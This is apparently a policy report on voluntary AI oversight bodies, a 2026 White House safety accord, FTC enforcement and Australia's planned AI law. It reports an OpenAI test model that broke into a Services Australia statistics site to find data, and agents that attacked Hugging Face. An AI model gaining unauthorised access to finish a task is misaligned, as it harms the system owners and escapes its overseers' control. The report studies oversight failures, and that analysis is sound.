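| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How demanding the minimum is, and whether it is the same for every company |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its size and its authority over other staff |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what methods they use, what they may see, what they publish and when they must finish |
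| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Who counts as independent, and what happens after a bad report |

These dates would allow a company to hire its auditor on 31 December, adopt its minimum standards on 31 January and hold its first committee meeting the same day. The auditor would have had no standards to check against before the meeting, so the committee would have to review compliance using only the company's own account. A second meeting a few months later would be much more useful, but the companies have not set a date for one.

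Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring specialists for six months and giving them access to its models and incident records, or by hiring a consultancy to read its policies for a week. The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and develop common standards. Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes Elon Musk describing this as "generally grading each other's homework." The planned Authority would also set qualifications for auditors, but it has not opened.

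### Could breaking the promise be illegal?

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Any legal force would most likely come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions. The FTC could therefore act against a company that falsely promised an audit, even if the company had no duty to promise one.

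The accord's wording makes such a case difficult. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments, criticizes the accord for saying "we believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The former official writes that government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can prove such statements false, and that the accord uses a firm "will" only in the promise to hold regular meetings.

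That reading is slightly too harsh. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, ends with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This is a claim about the companies' intentions, and it could be false. The December dates also make it possible to check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, although a company that only promised to "aim" for a committee meeting can miss the date without breaking its word.

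Suppose a developer tells hospitals that an independent auditor checks its safety controls under the accord. If the developer never hired an auditor, the claim is false and the FTC would have a strong case. If the auditor spent two days reading documents, the claim is literally true. The FTC would then have to show that hospitals reasonably took it to mean a more thorough check, which is hard when the accord doesn't define an audit. Even if the FTC won, a first case of deception usually leads to an order to stop, and the company faces fines only if it breaks the order. This process could take years, and the developer might release several new models in that time.

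The FTC was already investigating AI developers when the companies signed the accord, so the investigation can't have started as an attempt to enforce it. The FTC confirmed on 30 September, the day after the signing, that it was examining the risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and others pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation began in the summer, and a source quoted in CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says* said it started before the Hugging Face attack.

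On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It also asked for marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The marketing materials could be important because advertisements are better evidence of what a company told its customers than a document the president posted online. The FTC confirmed the investigation but did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

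The FTC also planned to demand information from METR, which has investigated safety incidents for the developers. If the FTC can obtain auditors' records, a company that fails an audit can't rely on keeping the result secret. But companies then also have a reason to show their auditors less, or to hire auditors who keep few records.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson attended the meeting and is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December dates with the companies. He knows what they promised, which could help him enforce it. But he belongs to an administration that has presented the accord as a success and may not want to show that it failed. Ferguson said in September that existing laws were easily sufficient for AI, according to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*. An unnamed senior FTC official said that the agency was not telling the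 companies to stop and that nothing in the investigation should hinder the race to build superintelligence.

States could also try suing under consumer protection law over a false claim about the accord, whether or not the FTC acted. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law on 13 October, Engadget reports.

### What happened to the 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the Biden White House, and nine more joined over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how well all 16 had kept them.

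The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tested its models for dangerous abilities or offered rewards for reporting flaws. They looked for answers in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its published documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, and the whole group settled disagreements.

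The average score was 53 percent. Apple, which joined last, scored 13.3 percent, and no company got full marks. These are the results for the companies that signed the 2026 accord, along with Microsoft and Amazon:

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | Signed the 2026 accord? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | No |
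| Amazon | 66.7% | No |
| Meta | 66.7% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | Yes |
| xAI | Did not take part | Yes |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the rest. Membership helped them earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one point adds only 3.3 percentage points to a score, so it explains little of the gap. Members may simply have the most staff to test models and write reports.

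Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 got the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to a government-run consortium. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

The promise most like the accord's second layer was to empower the teams responsible for trust and safety. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, scored the point for it. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, did not. It will therefore be much harder for outsiders to tell whether a team has any authority than it will be to form one by 31 December.

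A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe in detail how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did, since a developer might have tested its models anyway. The vague wording also made scoring difficult, and the two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores.

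The study recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies making them and let the public check compliance, for example through a report from each company after six months. The accord suits its companies reasonably well because it applies only to those with frontier models, though Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. The December dates made it more precise. But it doesn't require public reports, so a repeat of the study could find the same gaps in the evidence. Under the suggested six-month schedule, the first reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

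### A baseline for law, or a list of existing practices?

AI Central, a blog, argues that the companies promised only what they were already doing. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports more cautiously that companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them. AI Central's claim fits Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well, since both already used outside evaluators and had board-level safety bodies, but the blog doesn't show that it fits Nvidia or xAI. The December deadlines required nothing new of companies that already had a team and an auditor, but the accord may have led to real changes at any that did not.

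Writing down an existing practice can still be useful, because a company that later drops it has to explain why. But one critic, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord also omits the slowdown that Amodei had called for earlier that month.

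Townhall, a conservative site, argues that the market will enforce the accord, because a company that releases unsafe AI risks lawsuits and the loss of customers and investors. A visible disaster would probably have those effects. But if audits are secret, customers can't avoid a developer with weak controls before an accident, so this argument is a reason to publish the audits.

Supporters argue more convincingly that the accord gives legislators a framework. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. National Law Review suggests that a legal duty to have effective controls and independent tests would stay relevant longer than detailed technical rules, which new technology would soon make obsolete. Congress could keep the four layers and add what the accord lacks, such as standards for auditors' independence and rules on reporting. Companies that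 had publicly committed to the layers would find it awkward to call them unworkable.

AI Central sees the same possibility as a danger, because the largest developers would have written the rules and already complied with them, while smaller rivals would have to pay for new teams and audits. The objection is weaker if a law, like the accord, covers only frontier models, though it would still matter to a startup about to build one.

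The people involved disagree about whether a law should follow. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. The Force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due on about 1 February 2027, the day after the accord's last deadline.

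## What the bodies have in common and where they differ

Companies set up most of these bodies, pay for them and choose at least some of the people who run them. The bodies differ more in how much they can find out and what happens to a company that ignores them. In this table, the cost of leaving is what a company loses if it quits the body or closes it. The table includes FINRA, where membership is compulsory, for comparison.

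| Body | Who pays | Who appoints | Access | Power to compel | What it publishes | Cost of leaving | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT | Members | Founders hold three of five board seats; members elect two | Hashes, but not the originals | None after a company joins | Annual totals and its advisers' criticism | Loss of alerts and the database | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members | Members | What members choose to share | None known | Occasional updates without totals | Loss of warnings | None |
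| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Trustees, whom Meta chooses | Case files, minus what Meta withholds | Rulings on individual posts | Rulings with reasons | Bad publicity | None |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | DeepMind | DeepMind | Software, contracts and data centre | None | Annual reports and audits | Some criticism | None for the panel |
| Google's council | No known budget | Google | None; it never met | None | Nothing | About a week of bad publicity | None |
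| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Axon | Products in development | None | Reports | Resignations, but no visible loss of sales | None |
| Anthropic's Trust | Probably Anthropic | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Notice of some actions, and what managers tell it | Election and removal of four of seven directors | Very little | Unclear, because the override terms are secret | None |
| OpenAI's Committee | OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Managers' safety briefings | Delay or halt of a release | Very little | Notice to two attorneys general | Partly: those attorneys general |
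| INPO | Nuclear operators | Nuclear operators | Plants, records and staff at work | Explanations to other chief executives | No grades | Trouble with insurance | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Responsible Care | Chemical companies | Their trade association | Self-assessments; audits of procedures from 2005 | Certification from 2005 | Members' policies, unevenly | Loss of association membership | None for the code |
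| FINRA | Brokerages | Its board and member firms | Any records it requests | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Rules and disciplinary cases | The right to deal with the public | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Planned Standards Authority | Probably its founders | Its founders | Undecided | None announced | Standards | Little | None |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Each company | What the contract allows | None | Nothing required | Embarrassment | The FTC, for deception only |

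None of the voluntary bodies combines good access, power over important decisions and freedom to publish. DeepMind Health's reviewers could inspect the company and publish what they found, but DeepMind could ignore them. OpenAI's Committee can stop a model's release, but the public doesn't know which releases it has delayed. INPO's inspectors see almost everything at a nuclear plant but keep their grades secret. Companies seem willing to let outsiders look closely as long as they can't act on what they see or can't talk about it.

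Companies also keep some influence over who oversees them. Google picked its council directly, while Meta picks the trustees who appoint the Oversight Board's members. The extra step makes interference by Meta slower and easier to notice.

Only outside pressure makes it hard for a company to leave one of these bodies. That pressure comes from an insurer for INPO and from federal law for FINRA. X could leave GIFCT without facing a fine, higher insurance premiums or questions from a regulator.

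### Secure money and binding power

Secure funding seems to help a body survive and be candid, but it gives the company no particular reason to listen. Meta's Oversight Board is funded through an irrevocable trust. This funding has helped the members rebuke Meta publicly, but Meta did not bring back the fact-checkers. INPO is funded by fees from the companies it inspects, yet its criticism was very influential at Peach Bottom once the plant needed permission to restart.

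Bodies with binding power do somewhat better at constraining companies. Meta obeys the Oversight Board's rulings on posts, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed model releases, though most of the rulings place little burden on Meta and the burden of the delays on OpenAI is unknown. But binding power can still fail. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman but could not prevent his return, and some brokerages find FINRA's fines cheaper than compliance.

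Axon fits this explanation poorly. Its board had no binding power, yet Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras for six years after the board advised it to. Axon may have had its own reasons to wait, such as unreliable technology or fear of a public backlash. In general, a company follows a ruling when it expects to lose more by defying it than by obeying. A prior promise to obey means the company has more to lose by defying the ruling, but not always enough to make it comply.

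### The threat of law

Companies that regulate themselves because a government might otherwise do it are acting in what political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy", a phrase associated with the German scholar Fritz Scharpf. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models why this happens. Campaigners have to spend time and money to get a law passed, so companies can prevent one by making enough voluntary improvements that the campaign is no longer worth the trouble.

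Suppose a strict law would be worth $10 million to campaigners and getting it passed would cost them $6 million. If companies voluntarily provide improvements worth slightly more than $4 million, the campaigners give up, because the law would now gain them less than it costs to pass. After a disaster, passing the law might cost only $2 million, and the companies would have to provide improvements worth more than $8 million. If the legislature is deadlocked and the cost rises to $9 million, the companies need to provide only a little over $1 million.

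On this account, voluntary measures are weaker than the law they prevent, and companies have less reason to maintain them as the threat of regulation fades. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American companies cut their toxic releases more where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. This is useful evidence, but members of such groups may also complain to companies directly, so the threat of regulation may not be the only reason for the cuts.

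Responsible Care is harder to explain this way. Chemical companies adopted it under heavy pressure after Bhopal, but it did not speed up their progress on pollution. This is probably because the pressure came from the threat of a new law, which would apply to the whole industry. The industry could respond by founding an organisation, but a single company had little reason to do more, because its own emissions hardly affected whether legislators acted. INPO's members faced a different threat, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close one badly run plant and leave the others open.

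GIFCT and the White House accord both arose under the first kind of pressure. OpenAI's Committee is backed by some of the second kind, because the attorneys general of two states extracted specific promises from OpenAI.

The law also has to cover the relevant conduct. California already had an AI safety law, SB 53, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI afterwards asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In early September, the legislators behind AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois urged developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development and have third parties verify it. They said they did not see this as a replacement for government action (KTVU, 2026,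 *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*), so companies that joined such a pact would still have had reason to expect legislation.

Legal threats against individual companies therefore fit the record better than secure funding or binding power alone, but other pressures can also work. Google cancelled its council under pressure from its own employees, and Meta improved its cross-check program after a whistleblower and the Oversight Board exposed the program's failings.

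This comparison rests on about a dozen bodies, which differ in many ways at once. INPO has a regulator behind it, but it also has unusually good access, an insurer that requires membership, and members that don't compete commercially the way AI developers do. Nobody can say how well it would work if it lost one of these. The bodies also address different harms. Researchers can measure toxic emissions, but a body that prevents a rare catastrophe leaves little evidence that it did so.

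Much of the favourable evidence also comes from the companies and the bodies themselves, including Meta's figures on cross-check and the Frontier Model Forum's claims of safety improvements. Some of the other bodies might look as bad as Responsible Care if researchers could test them as thoroughly.

### Confidentiality and publication

Companies share more information with a body when they trust it to keep that information confidential, but outsiders can judge the body only if it discloses some of what it receives.

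Outsiders can catch a broken promise without special access if the promise is public. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have violated California's law with its latest releases. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said the company had not done so (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders cannot check the promises Frontier Model Forum members make to one another in this way, because the agreement is private.

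Secrecy can also protect a company from concerns its own staff might raise, which goes well beyond keeping a dangerous technique out of the wrong hands. Former employees of AI developers told a British parliamentary committee about contractual restrictions and financial pressures that discourage people from speaking up, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

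One compromise is to let companies report in confidence and limit how regulators may use the report. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has broken into a hospital's computers. If it reports this, it expects a $10 million fine. If it stays silent, it has a one in four chance of being caught and fined $20 million, or $5 million on average, so silence is cheaper. If the regulator promises not to base a fine on the company's own report, reporting becomes cheaper, at least in fines. The promise doesn't prevent bad publicity, which may worry the company more.

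An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended "limited-use protections" for information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could not use that information to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026)).

Another compromise is to tell different people different things at different times. The organisation that an agent has broken into needs the details immediately to repair its systems. Other developers need enough detail to check their own models. The public can wait for an account that leaves out the technique. A consortium of developers is poorly designed for informing the victim, because the victim usually isn't a member.

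### The Australian incident

While testing an experimental model in June 2026, OpenAI asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI did not intend to release the model, which lacked some of the company's usual safeguards. The model had trouble finding the figures and gained unauthorised access to a statistics site run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved some internal files and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI's review also found activity on three other government sites, although at least one case seems to have involved only public material.

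Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. The minister for government services released them in November after a senator asked for them. In Australian time, the 92 days between the access and the prime minister's office learning of it divide as follows:

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
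| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not noticed the access |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The warning was on its way through the Australian government |

OpenAI discovered the access only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review old tests. It then emailed an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and nobody opened the message for almost 36 hours. In the email, OpenAI offered a briefing and reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a public statement 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

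The Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI's Committee already existed. Other bodies might not have heard about the incident, and would have handled it differently if they had.

| Type of body | Who would have learned of the access, and when | Who could have ordered OpenAI to tell Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of developers, like the Frontier Model Forum | The other members, from mid-August, if OpenAI chose to warn them | Nobody |
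| Consortium with an incident procedure, like GIFCT | Members and relevant governments, once OpenAI raised the alarm | Nobody |
| Board that hears appeals, like Meta's | Nobody, unless OpenAI referred the case, because Services Australia did not know it had a complaint | The board, if its remit covered incidents |
| Advisory board, like DeepMind Health's or Axon's | Its members, if OpenAI briefed them or opened its test records | Nobody, but members free to speak could have told Australia themselves |
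| Safety committee, like OpenAI's | Its members, when managers briefed them | Possibly the committee, if warning a victim counts as reducing a risk |
| Trust that elects directors, like Anthropic's | The trustees, if managers or directors told them | The directors; the trust could replace them, but slowly |
| Peer inspectors, like INPO's | The inspectors, at their next visit | Any regulator behind them |
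| Self-regulatory organisation, like FINRA | Its examiners, when they asked for the records | The organisation or its supervising agency |
| Standards body or auditor, as planned in 2026 | The auditor, if the contract covered test records | The company's own board |

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the Forum's members or the Committee. Almost every route depends on OpenAI first noticing what its model had done, so none would reliably have helped during the first 54 days. Inspectors who happened to read the right records might have noticed sooner, but OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs. Better monitoring would have helped more, since OpenAI said its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff.

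OpenAI chose to wait another 29 days, during which it was publicly asking California for a stronger safety law. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" (Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic had found no Australian case of its own, so that claim had not been tested there.

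Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that both companies acknowledged the decision to notify was theirs and said they would welcome a law requiring it. They could have reported every incident without a law, but a company that does so alone looks more dangerous than rivals that don't report. A law would remove that disadvantage by making all of them report.

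### Australia's review and planned law

In September, the Australian government ordered a rapid review led by the prime minister's department. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it did not publish the findings, so outsiders can't tell what the reviewers concluded about OpenAI's conduct or the government's delay. Ministers said only that the incident was unacceptable and "the disclosure was inadequate".

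Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the main recommendations. The government should consider making it compulsory to report misaligned behaviour and computer attacks by AI agents within set deadlines. It should explore legal protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. It should also consider new criminal penalties, including a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm.

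The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further the same day and announced a law for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six planned duties:

- maintain security controls throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of models
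- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The plan would therefore combine access, compulsion and publication, which no voluntary body does. But the government does not intend to introduce the law until 2027, and it has not decided which companies the law would cover, what counts as an incident or what "rapidly" means.

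A strict deadline would have shortened the delay in the Medicare case by less than a third. If OpenAI had been required to report the access within three days of discovering it, the government would have heard 26 days earlier, but still about eight weeks after the access happened. The parliamentary committee's final report, published after the announcement, calls for a measure that could partly address the rest of the delay: evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", who might notice trouble before managers report it. Australia can't easily place evaluators in an American laboratory, so the committee suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.

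Penalties may also be hard to set. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, who wants company leaders to be criminally liable, said developers are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have broken the new law.
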